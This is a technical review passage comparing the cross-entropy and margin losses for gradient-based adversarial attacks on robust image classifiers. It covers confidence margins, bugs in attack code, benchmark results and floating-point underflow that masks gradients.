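Carlini and Wagner intended κ for a different purpose, which was to increase how often adversarial examples made on one model fool another. This already happens often, but they expected it to happen more when the first model misclassifies the examples with high confidence. They trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and tried the adversarial examples on the other. The success rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100 per cent. When they trained the second model with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40. They concluded that a defence must also withstand high-confidence examples made on an undefended model. Testing with these examples works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

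Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar sweep against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model. The source models had the same architecture as that model but were trained ordinarily. Sharma and Chen attacked either one source model or three at once, using 1,000 test images. The table gives the percentage of examples from the original Carlini-Wagner attack that fooled the robust model.

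| κ | Targeted, one source | Targeted, three sources | Untargeted, one source | Untargeted, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 69.4 | 8.5 | 71.3 |
| 50 | 51.5 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 99.1 |
| 70 | 75.8 | 34.8 | 89.7 | 99.0 |

Sharma and Chen were mainly promoting their own elastic-net attack, which adds an l1 penalty, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. It transferred better than the Carlini-Wagner attack at every κ. With three sources and a chosen target, it succeeded 27.4 per cent of the time at κ = 10 and 98.5 per cent at κ = 50. Its success rate also fell at κ = 70, to 67.2 per cent.

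They don't explain the fall, but the success test inside such attacks may. In the version published by THU-ML, a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University, the code subtracts κ from the target's logit before checking whether it is still the largest. If κ is 70 and the target's logit leads by only 60, the image counts as a failure, and the attack may return nothing useful for it. A lead of 70 in a chosen class is harder to reach on three models at once than on one, which is consistent with the fall appearing only in the second column of results.

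Neither experiment had a perturbation budget, so a higher κ also meant a larger perturbation. In Sharma and Chen's targeted attacks from three sources, the average l2 distance of successful examples grew from 2.5 at κ = 10 to 8.0 at κ = 50. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.55 at κ = 10 and 0.99 at κ = 50, on a model trained to resist changes of 0.3. The sweep supports their argument that the l∞ norm is a poor measure of how visible a change is, but it doesn't show how much κ helps when the budget is fixed.

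The transfer results of Mądry and colleagues use a fixed budget of 0.3. They made the examples on an independently trained copy of the robust network. The attacked model, which classifies 98.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, kept 97.0 per cent accuracy with κ = 0 and 96.4 per cent with κ = 50. The higher κ therefore increased the loss of accuracy by a third, from 1.8 points to 2.4. This is as expected, because with κ = 0 the image stops just past the copy's decision boundary, often with part of the budget unused, and the other model's boundary may lie a little further on. The comparison with cross-entropy is less clear. With examples from the same copy, 40 steps of PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 96.0 per cent, slightly lower than either margin attack did. With examples from a network with a different architecture, accuracy was 96.4 per cent for cross-entropy and 95.7 per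 cent for the margin loss with κ = 50.

Raising κ in a library implementation doesn't always produce high-confidence examples. The CW function in adversarial-attacks-pytorch uses κ in its loss but not in its success test. It keeps the misclassified image along the path that is closest to the original. The search starts at the original and moves outwards, so this is usually the first image to cross the boundary, whatever κ is. Someone who sets κ = 40 for a transfer test will then get examples much like those for κ = 0.

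### What a kappa of 50 means on different models

κ is a difference of logits, and the scale of the logits varies greatly between models. A margin of κ means that the rival class's probability is exp(κ) times that of the true class, which is about 148 times for κ = 5 and 5 × 10²¹ times for κ = 50. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves every predicted class unchanged, but the same κ then corresponds to a margin only a tenth as large in the original logits.

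Defensive distillation is an extreme case. It divides the logits by a temperature during training, so the network learns to make them larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of all the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at temperature 100. The margin can't exceed this sum, so κ = 50 is several times more than a typical unaltered image could reach on the first network. On the second, it corresponds to about 0.6 on the first network's scale.

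Adversarial training makes margins small. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, measured the gap between the two largest logits, which equals −m for a correctly classified image. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the gaps clustered near zero and few exceeded five. The same network had much larger gaps after ordinary training.

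This gap also differs between robust models. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, used it to predict which images an attack can break within a budget of 8/255. The threshold below which 95 per cent of the breakable images fall was 1.42 for one model and 11.04 for another, a ResNet-18 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. Setting κ = 5 therefore requires a lead more than three times the threshold on the first model, but less than half the threshold on the second. Attacks within this budget mostly fail on images with larger gaps, so they seldom raise the margin by much more than the threshold and cannot reach κ = 50 on either model.

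A percentile of a model's own margins is a safer basis for choosing κ than their average. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) shows in histograms that margins on adversarially trained models have long tails, and that average margins differ little between training methods even where the distributions differ.

The loss curves that Mądry and colleagues plot for single images show which networks a κ of 50 would affect. Against networks with ordinary training, PGD drove cross-entropy to around 150 on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the margin is at most 2.2 below cross-entropy at such values, so it was far above 50, and a hinge at 50 would have stopped the attack early. Against the adversarially trained networks, the loss levelled off at no more than about 5 and 0.3 respectively. The margin can't exceed the cross-entropy, so on robust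 models like these a hinge at 50 never acts, and the loss is the same as the unclipped margin.

All of this assumes that the attack receives logits. The instructions for Carlini's code specify a model without the softmax. If the model returns probabilities, the margin can't exceed 1, so a κ of 5 or 50 has no effect. The attack then increases a gap between probabilities, which was among the weakest of the seven objectives in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. Sharma and Chen describe κ as a margin between predicted probabilities, although their formula uses logits.

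### Two coding errors

Programmers write the clipped loss in two ways. The CW function in adversarial-attacks-pytorch minimises max(−m, −κ), and *pgd_attack.py* in effect minimises max(κ − m, 0). Both are correct and differ only by a constant, but κ has a minus sign in the first and a plus sign in the second. If the sign from one form is used in the other, the loss becomes constant at m = −κ, before the attack has succeeded.

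In the linear example, a sign error with κ = 1 stops the attack after two steps, at a margin of −0.5 and one step short of success. With κ = 5 the attack never moves, because the original margin of −2.1 is already above −5. On Seguin and colleagues' robust network, where few gaps exceed five, the attack would leave almost every image unchanged, so the model would seem nearly as accurate as it is without an attack. Tests with default settings often miss the error because it has no effect at κ = 0, the default in many libraries. Signs of the error are a loss that is already zero at the first step and robust accuracy that rises as κ rises.

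The other error is in the search for the rival. To exclude the true class, code often multiplies its logit by zero and then takes the maximum over all classes, but this leaves the true class in the list with a value of zero. This does no harm if some wrong class has a positive logit, but if all wrong logits are negative, the maximum is zero. With logits of 1, −0.5 and −2 and the first class true, the code compares the true class's logit with 0 instead of −0.5. That zero doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient becomes −∇z_y instead of ∇z_k − ∇z_y. The attack still lowers the true class's logit but no longer raises the rival's.

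A small κ makes this worse. Suppose the attack has brought the logits to −0.2, −0.5 and −2. The classifier is still correct, but the code computes a margin of 0.2, so with κ = 0 the hinge ends the attack. With κ = 50 the attack would continue. If Mądry and colleagues' κ = 0 run on MNIST contained this error, such early stops could explain part of the 0.1-point gap between their two results.

Confidently classified images are the most exposed to this error, because when a network gives one class a large positive logit, the other logits are often all negative. Adding 10 to every logit would usually make the error harmless, even though it would not change the classifier's probabilities or predictions.

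The copy of the CIFAR-10 challenge script fixes the problem by subtracting 10,000 from the true class's entry after setting it to zero, so that this entry can never be the maximum. A copy of the MNIST script, also called *pgd_attack.py*, lacks this term and has the error. It sets κ to 50, which prevents the early stop on a robust model but doesn't restore the rival's gradient.

The CW function in adversarial-attacks-pytorch has the error twice, because it extracts the logit of the true or target class in the same way and so replaces a negative value with zero. This matters most in targeted attacks, where the target logit often starts negative. A target logit of −3 counts as 0, and the loss has no gradient to raise it. The attack can only lower the highest logits and rely on the target logit rising as a side effect. If all the logits become negative first, both terms are zero and the margin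 term's gradient vanishes, whether or not the target has the highest logit.

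## Which loss finds more adversarial examples on adversarially trained models?

Neither loss finds more adversarial examples on every adversarially trained network. In the largest recent comparison, the margin loss found more on all the CIFAR networks, but the two losses found nearly the same number on most ImageNet networks. Older tests on CIFAR-10 showed little difference between them.

### Twenty-nine networks from a public leaderboard

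In the March 2025 version of their paper, Xie and colleagues attacked 29 adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Ten were for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and eleven for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They tested each loss with 100 steps of PGD and with 100 steps of APGD. The l∞ budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

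They also tested Croce and Hein's Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under PGD for a few of the networks. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack takes far more compute than PGD and is included as a reference.

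| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 73.60 | 71.56 | 71.61 | 70.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 48.19 | 43.90 | 43.93 | 42.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 38.98 | 36.72 | 37.20 | 35.04 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.42 | 58.63 | 59.17 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 57.26 | 56.28 | 56.69 | 54.30 |
| ImageNet | RWRN-101-2 | 51.02 | 51.22 | 51.65 | 48.96 |

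Medians over all the networks in each dataset show the pattern more clearly. They also limit the influence of two unusual entries, labelled "Mixing", which combine an accurate classifier with a robust one. On those two, the margin loss led by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks on which margin beat cross-entropy, PGD | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 11 |
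| Networks on which margin beat cross-entropy, APGD | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 11 |
| Median lead of margin over cross-entropy, PGD | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Median excess of cross-entropy over AutoAttack, PGD | 2.9 points | 4.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Median excess of margin over AutoAttack, PGD | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

On a typical CIFAR network, switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss closes about two thirds of the gap with AutoAttack in the number of adversarial examples found, using no extra compute, but on a typical ImageNet network the switch closes almost none of it.

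The margin loss also beat DLR under PGD on 28 of the 29 networks, and the exception is probably a typo. Its average lead over DLR was about 0.15 points on the CIFAR datasets and 0.6 on ImageNet. DLR was weaker than cross-entropy on eight of the eleven ImageNet networks.

Several numbers in Xie and colleagues' table look wrong:

- For the CIFAR-10 network WRN-A4, the table gives 67.87 for PGD with the margin loss and 66.82 for APGD. Elsewhere on CIFAR-10 these two attacks differ by at most 0.24, so the first number was probably meant to be 66.87. The table's own difference column uses 67.87, so the slip must have come before that calculation.
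- For ConvNeXt-L, APGD has the same 58.15 under DLR as under cross-entropy, while PGD with DLR has 59.17. Someone probably copied the number across.
- For Swin-L, APGD with the margin loss has 59.63, which is 0.32 higher than PGD. On every other network it is lower than PGD or within 0.02 of it. If the true value is 59.23, the margin loss narrowly wins this network, and the ImageNet count for APGD becomes 6 of 11.
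- Two CIFAR-100 entries in the difference column don't match the rest of their rows. They concern only a modified margin loss that Xie and colleagues propose.

None of these changes the medians in the second table.

### Why ImageNet is nearly a tie

The two losses perform similarly even though both attacks miss some adversarial examples. On ConvNeXt-L, AutoAttack broke another 2.0 per cent of images beyond those broken with cross-entropy, and another 2.2 per cent beyond those broken with the margin loss. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1 per cent of RobustBench's ensemble on ImageNet, but no ImageNet network in Xie and colleagues' table comes that close under either loss. Different networks or step sizes might account for the disagreement.

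The number of classes can explain only part of the pattern. A cross-entropy step pushes toward all the wrong classes at once, so the margin loss should have a larger advantage when there are more classes. Its lead grew from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but almost vanished on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. More classes may also hurt the margin loss, because each step targets only one wrong class when several others may be nearly as promising. Its gap to AutoAttack did grow with the number of classes, from 1.0 to 1.4 to 2.2 points.

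The smaller budget is a plausible reason for cross-entropy's improvement on ImageNet. With 4/255 instead of 8/255, the attack can move the image only half as far, so an initial step in a poor direction can do less harm. An earlier comparison by Croce and Hein, which includes two networks tested at 4/255, offers slight support. Cross-entropy and the margin loss were level on the CIFAR-10 network, at about 57.4 per cent, and cross-entropy was slightly ahead on the ImageNet network. But two networks are very few, and a proper test would attack the same network at several budgets.

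Architecture is a less convincing explanation for the near tie on ImageNet. Most of the ImageNet networks are transformers or ConvNeXts, while most of the CIFAR networks are wide residual networks. But the margin loss led by 2.3 and 3.1 points on the two CIFAR-100 transformers, and cross-entropy led by 0.2 points on RWRN-101-2, an ImageNet residual network. However, nine of the eleven ImageNet networks come from two papers, so something shared in their training could produce the near tie.

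Which loss finds more adversarial examples also depends on the images. Xie and colleagues attacked five of the ImageNet networks on a million photographs selected from a web dataset. The photographs had no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's original prediction.

| Network | Margin's lead on ImageNet | Margin's lead on web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 0.16 | 1.60 |
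| Mixing | 7.76 | 10.40 |
| ConvNeXt-L | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-L+CS | −0.01 | 1.76 |
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 5.34 |

The Swin-B result on web photographs may be another copying error, since 16.9 also appears under a different attack in that row. Even without that result, the margin loss did better on the web photographs than on the ImageNet test set for every other network, so the near tie isn't a fixed property of these networks. Perhaps the networks were less sure of their predictions on the web photographs and divided the remaining probability among more classes, which would pull the cross-entropy step further from the rival class.

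### The results from 2017 and 2020

Mądry and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy by one percentage point more than the margin attack, even though the margin attack had ten more steps. On MNIST, where both attacks took 40 steps from one random start, the model's accuracy was 93.2 per cent under the cross-entropy attack and 94.0 per cent under the margin attack.

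The margin loss did much worse when Mądry and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 examples on an independently trained copy of the network. The original network kept 78.7 per cent accuracy on the margin examples, compared with 64.2 per cent on examples from only seven cross-entropy steps. The hinge is a likely cause, since they label this attack "CW" rather than "CW+", their name for the version with κ = 50.

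In 2020, Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist l∞ attacks. They ran APGD, as well as PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes each. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They used the whole test set except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.46 with the margin loss and 48.53 with DLR.

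The average makes the margin loss look far better than cross-entropy, but a few networks produce most of the difference. A gap of 4.54 points over 43 networks adds up to about 195 points. Three networks with masked gradients, on which cross-entropy fails badly, supply about 148 of them:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, CIFAR-10, without adversarial training | 85.58 | 0.1 | 85 |
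| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 78.94 | 40.0 | 39 |
| Taghanaki, MNIST | 23.83 | 0.0 | 24 |

These three networks account for about three quarters of the total. The other 40 share the remaining 47 points, an average of about 1.2 each. Even this average is high for an ordinary robust network, because about 35 of the 47 points come from eleven defences whose published robust accuracy AutoAttack cut by more than 10 points. On the other 29 networks, the margin loss leads by an average of only 0.4 points.

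Sixteen of these 29 are CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. The margin loss found more adversarial examples on eight of them, cross-entropy found more on seven, and the two were practically level on one. On average, the margin loss led by less than 0.2 points. The table shows some of these networks, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Lead of margin | AutoAttack |
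|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 56.76 | 55.07 | 1.69 | 53.42 |
| Carmon | 61.47 | 60.48 | 0.99 | 59.53 |
| Hendrycks | 57.00 | 56.20 | 0.80 | 54.92 |
| Qin | 55.45 | 54.99 | 0.46 | 52.84 |
| Engstrom | 51.52 | 51.94 | −0.42 | 49.25 |
| Ding | 49.36 | 50.25 | −0.89 | 41.44 |
| Mądry | 44.56 | 45.6 | −1.1 | 44.04 |
| Alayrac | 59.86 | 61.13 | −1.27 | 56.03 |

Cross-entropy kept its one-point advantage on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network when both losses had equal steps and restarts. It lost its advantage on their MNIST network, where APGD left about 89.4 per cent accuracy with either loss. If Mądry and colleagues used the copy of the MNIST attack script with the faulty search for the rival class, that fault would have weakened the margin attack in their original test. The longer attack and extra restarts could also have closed the gap.

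DLR's better overall average comes from a small number of defences on which the margin loss fails. On the ordinary networks of Rice, Carmon, Alayrac and Mądry, DLR found fewer adversarial examples than the margin loss did.

Under l2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference. Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.5 and one ImageNet network at ε = 3. With APGD, cross-entropy found more adversarial examples on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the margin loss found more on the fifth, by 0.2 points. The margin loss also found more on ImageNet, by 0.8 points, or eight of the 1,000 images.

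### The training method may decide the winner

The margin loss outperforms cross-entropy much more consistently on the newer CIFAR-10 networks than on those from 2020. Training methods changed in between, and a small experiment in *MemLoss* suggests that they matter. It compares several training methods, all with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255. The cross-entropy attack had five restarts, while the description of the margin attack mentions none.

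| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | Lead of margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.17 | 48.36 | −0.19 | 45.83 |
| TRADES | 51.72 | 49.90 | 1.82 | 48.84 |
| MART | 52.71 | 48.84 | 3.87 | 47.22 |
| HAT | 49.93 | 48.65 | 1.28 | 47.41 |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97 | 50.89 | 2.08 | 49.79 |
| MemLoss with HAT | 52.22 | 50.59 | 1.63 | 49.24 |

Standard adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, trains the network on images that PGD has altered to increase cross-entropy. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the network's probabilities change under attack. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and HAT is designed to avoid margins larger than robustness requires. The two losses performed about equally against models from standard adversarial training, but the margin loss was clearly stronger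 against models from every other method, despite its apparent disadvantage in restarts.

The choice of loss also changed the ranking of the defences. MART looked a point more robust than TRADES under cross-entropy, but a point less robust under the margin loss. MART also ranked below TRADES under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein's results only partly fit this explanation. Cross-entropy found more adversarial examples on Mądry and colleagues' network, and the margin loss found more on a TRADES network, by about 1.1 points. But the margin loss also had a large lead on Rice's network, which was trained with standard adversarial training and early stopping. TRADES is common among the leading CIFAR networks, so it could account for some of the margin loss's lead in Xie and colleagues' results. They didn't vary the training method while keeping the rest fixed, so their table can't show whether it does.

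### What a fair comparison needs

Many published gaps between the losses are only one or two points, and differences in the attack's settings can easily be as large.

Adding steps to an attack usually reduces accuracy much more when the attack has few steps than when it already has many. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, going from 7 to 20 cross-entropy steps reduced accuracy from 50.0 to 45.8 per cent. On a network trained with MemLoss and TRADES, going from 40 to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy only from 52.23 to 52.10 per cent.

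On the same network, using five starts instead of one reduced accuracy by 0.29 points. This is more than cross-entropy's 0.19-point lead after standard adversarial training in the *MemLoss* table, so giving both losses the same number of restarts might have reversed that result. Restarts can matter much more on MNIST, where using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy under Mądry and colleagues' 40-step cross-entropy attack from 93.2 to 90.4 per cent. That drop is more than three times the gap between the two losses.

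Step size can reverse a comparison too. Croce and Hein report these accuracies for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under PGD without momentum:

| Step size | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 44.93 | 45.98 |
| ε/4 | 44.83 | 45.82 |
| 2ε | 46.46 | 47.47 |

Cross-entropy finds more adversarial examples than the margin loss at every step size, but a margin attack with a well-tuned step size of ε/4 finds more than a cross-entropy attack with a badly tuned step size of 2ε. A fair test gives each loss the same number of trials to find a good step size, then compares the best results.

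APGD is meant to make this tuning unnecessary. In Croce and Hein's tests, it beat the best of the six PGD variants on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* finds that APGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes worse. In Xie and colleagues' results, switching from PGD to APGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on CIFAR-100, far less than switching to the margin loss. On ImageNet, the switch to APGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points with cross-entropy and hardly at all with the margin loss, so cross-entropy beat the margin loss on six of the eleven networks with APGD, compared with three with PGD.

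Xie and colleagues repeated the test with Adam on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. The margin loss found more adversarial examples on all six, and its lead was larger than with sign steps each time. On the transformer ViT-B+CS, the lead grew from 0.33 to 1.46 points. But Adam weakened both attacks, and on that network cross-entropy with sign steps (55.34 per cent) was more effective than the margin loss with Adam (55.93 per cent). A large gap between the losses can therefore reflect an optimiser that works poorly with both.

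How successes are counted can favour one loss. An attack that returns the image with the highest loss along its path can discard a success under cross-entropy but not under the margin loss. A fair comparison therefore counts a success at any point on the path. Xie and colleagues' pseudocode for their own attack keeps the image with the highest loss. If they scored cross-entropy PGD the same way, that rule accounts for some of the margin loss's lead.

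Small gaps may also be due to chance in the choice of test images. In Liu and colleagues' test on a ResNet-34, cross-entropy PGD and their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack gave different results on about 3.4 per cent of images. If two attacks differ on that share of 10,000 images, the gap between them has a standard error of nearly 0.2 points, so a gap below about 0.4 points is weak evidence that either loss is better. Seven of the eleven ImageNet gaps under PGD are smaller than that.

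### Other recent evidence

Few other papers from 2025 and 2026 change only the loss and keep everything else fixed. Yu and colleagues write that PGD with cross-entropy frequently overestimates robustness, which fits the CIFAR results better than the ImageNet ones. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) gives an example from outside the standard benchmarks. Its experiments began with APGD and cross-entropy at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image completely. On one network, CaiT-C, the attack could not reduce accuracy to zero even after extensive tuning. As long as the network can output more than one class, an adversarial example exists for every image at this budget, so the attack must have missed some.

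The researchers then switched to a loss they call "modified DLR". Its printed formula has no denominator, so the loss is the plain margin. They don't report the two losses side by side across their networks, so the case shows that cross-entropy can fail but not how often the margin loss would do better.

Attacking with both losses is worthwhile only if they succeed on different images. Xie and colleagues checked this on the ten CIFAR-10 networks by adding a second attack to their strongest single attack, which uses a modified margin loss. Adding PGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points on any network, or three images in 10,000. Adding PGD with the plain margin loss lowered it by 0.34 points on the Mixing network and by at most 0.05 on the others.

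## Why does cross-entropy sometimes fail where the margin loss succeeds?

On three networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, cross-entropy and the margin loss differed by 24 to 85 points. The best-understood cause of such a difference is rounding. A very confident network gives the wrong classes probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero too.

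### A logit gap of 120

Suppose the true class has a logit of 130 and two wrong classes have logits of 10 and 5. The attack runs in single precision, the 32-bit number format that most deep-learning code uses.

1. The softmax code subtracts the largest logit from all three, because exp(130) is too large for the format. This leaves 0, −120 and −125.
2. The exponentials are 1, 8 × 10⁻⁵³ and 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the last two become zero. This is called underflow.
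3. The probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0, and cross-entropy is −log 1 = 0.
4. The derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, p_j for the wrong classes and p_y − 1 for the true class, are all zero.
5. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by the network's own derivatives, so the gradient is zero at every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, and the image stays where it is.

Every later step repeats the same calculation at the same point. A larger step size doesn't help, and a random restart helps only if it lands where the gap is much smaller. The attack would work normally in exact arithmetic, since the sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

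The margin here is −120. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the rival's logit and −1 with respect to the true class's, however large the gap, because the margin contains no exponential. If each sign step raised the margin by 25, the fifth step would cause a misclassification.

### When part of the gradient survives

The cross-entropy gradient starts to lose accuracy well before the gap reaches 120. The softmax denominator is 1 + exp(−gap), plus smaller terms for the other classes. In single precision, this sum rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 16.6. The derivative with respect to the true class's logit, p_y − 1, is then zero, while the rival's probability is still positive.

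With a gap of 20, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The correct gradient is roughly that probability times (∇z_k − ∇z_y), but the computer returns the probability times ∇z_k alone. The attack step therefore accounts for the rival's logit but not the true class's. If ∇z_k is (1, 0.5) and ∇z_y is (−1, 2), the correct direction is (2, −1.5) and the computed one is (1, 0.5), so the second pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction.

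The last column below gives the underflow thresholds from *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023). The middle column follows from each format's precision near 1, assuming that one wrong class dominates the others.

| Number format | True class's term becomes zero at a gap of about | Whole gradient becomes zero at a gap of about |
|---|---|---|
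| Half precision (16 bits) | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | 744.44 |

Averaging the loss over a batch lowers the last threshold a little. With 1,000 images, averaging makes every derivative 1,000 times smaller, which has the same effect as adding 7 to the gap.

### Dividing the logits

Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is an extreme case. Yu and Xu's histogram shows gaps of up to about 25,000 between the network's two largest logits, so cross-entropy would still fail on most images even in double precision.

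Croce and Hein attacked this network with 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD on 1,000 test images, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. For example, a logit gap of 10,000 becomes 1,000, 100 or 10 when divided by 10, 100 or 1,000, and only the last is small enough for both parts of the gradient to remain nonzero in single precision.

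Rescaling changes no predictions, so it neither creates nor removes adversarial examples. Yet anyone could make a network look robust by multiplying its last layer by a large constant. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also by Croce and Hein, points out that cross-entropy PGD gets stuck on any correctly classified image if the multiplier is large enough. The margin's gradient keeps its direction and grows in proportion to the multiplier, although an extreme enough rescaling could in principle break the margin loss too.

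A large logit gap is therefore poor evidence of robustness. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) uses a linear approximation to estimate the perturbation needed for an error as the gap divided by the size of its gradient. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 scales the gap and its gradient equally, so the ratio doesn't change. The paper also finds that adversarial training helps mainly by shrinking the gradients, which fall far more than the gaps do.

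### The three networks with the largest differences

The table sets the APGD results for the three networks beside their accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack, all in per cent.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 78.94 | 40.0 | 40.22 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10, without adversarial training | 93.52 | 85.58 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
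| Taghanaki, MNIST | 98.86 | 23.83 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

On the Atzmon network, APGD and all six versions of PGD left accuracy at exactly 78.94 per cent under cross-entropy. Their step sizes ranged from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget, so the identical results suggest that the optimiser had almost no gradients to use. The margin attack was slightly stronger than the full AutoAttack ensemble. The same failure was milder on Atzmon and colleagues' MNIST network, where accuracy was 98.79 per cent under cross-entropy and about 92.9 per cent under the margin loss.

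The cause is less clear for the Taghanaki network. Attacks using cross-entropy broke about three quarters of the images, and PGD with a fixed step size did better than APGD, leaving about 20 per cent of the images unbroken. Croce and Hein give no separate diagnosis for this network, so underflow is only one possible explanation.

Pang and colleagues' defence also produces large gaps, but rescaling helps the attack much less. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the defence's largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24 to 18 per cent, probably because the wrong logits are nearly equal. After the division, all nine wrong classes have similar probabilities, so the cross-entropy step pushes towards all of them at once and reaches none.

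Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the network's internal features towards the reference point of each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5 per cent. They left readers to test, as an exercise, whether PGD with the margin loss could also bring accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein's result of about 0.1 per cent accuracy suggests that it can.

### Saturation outside unusual defences

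Cross-entropy can also saturate on undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained ordinary networks and found that many images on which an attack failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. To fix this, they tried dividing the logits by a constant and, separately, running a targeted attack on the second most likely class. The targeted attack generally worked better.

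At a budget of 4/255, the repair lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network under PGD from 6.26 to 0.10 per cent. The ordinary and repaired attacks had the same total number of runs, so extra attempts don't explain the improvement. The repair also lowered the accuracy of a wide residual network for TinyImageNet under a one-step attack from 19.78 to 3.36 per cent.

Targeted cross-entropy attacks still work when saturation disables untargeted ones, because their gradient is then almost the same as the margin loss's. A targeted attack on class k increases log p_k, whose gradient is ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j. When p_y is close to 1, the sum is close to ∇z_y, so the attack follows approximately the full margin gradient, ∇z_k − ∇z_y.

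*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to untargeted gradient attacks after training at high temperatures, with the logits divided by a large constant. Softmax saturation would produce the same pattern, so the claim needs to be tested with rescaled logits, targeted attacks or the margin loss.

Two-class models give the cleanest evidence that floating-point error can cause the failure, because with two classes the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction in exact arithmetic. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two classifiers trained on voting data. The classifiers often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The paper traced the problem to floating-point instability in PyTorch on NVIDIA hardware and overcame it with a modified DLR loss, since the standard version needs a third-largest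 logit, which a two-class model doesn't have.

Logits can also be too small. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 19 models and singled out four with unusual logits. Some had very large logits, while others gave all classes such similar probabilities that the loss hardly changed between steps. On these four, cross-entropy PGD overestimated robustness by more than 7 points relative to stronger attacks, much more than on the other 15.

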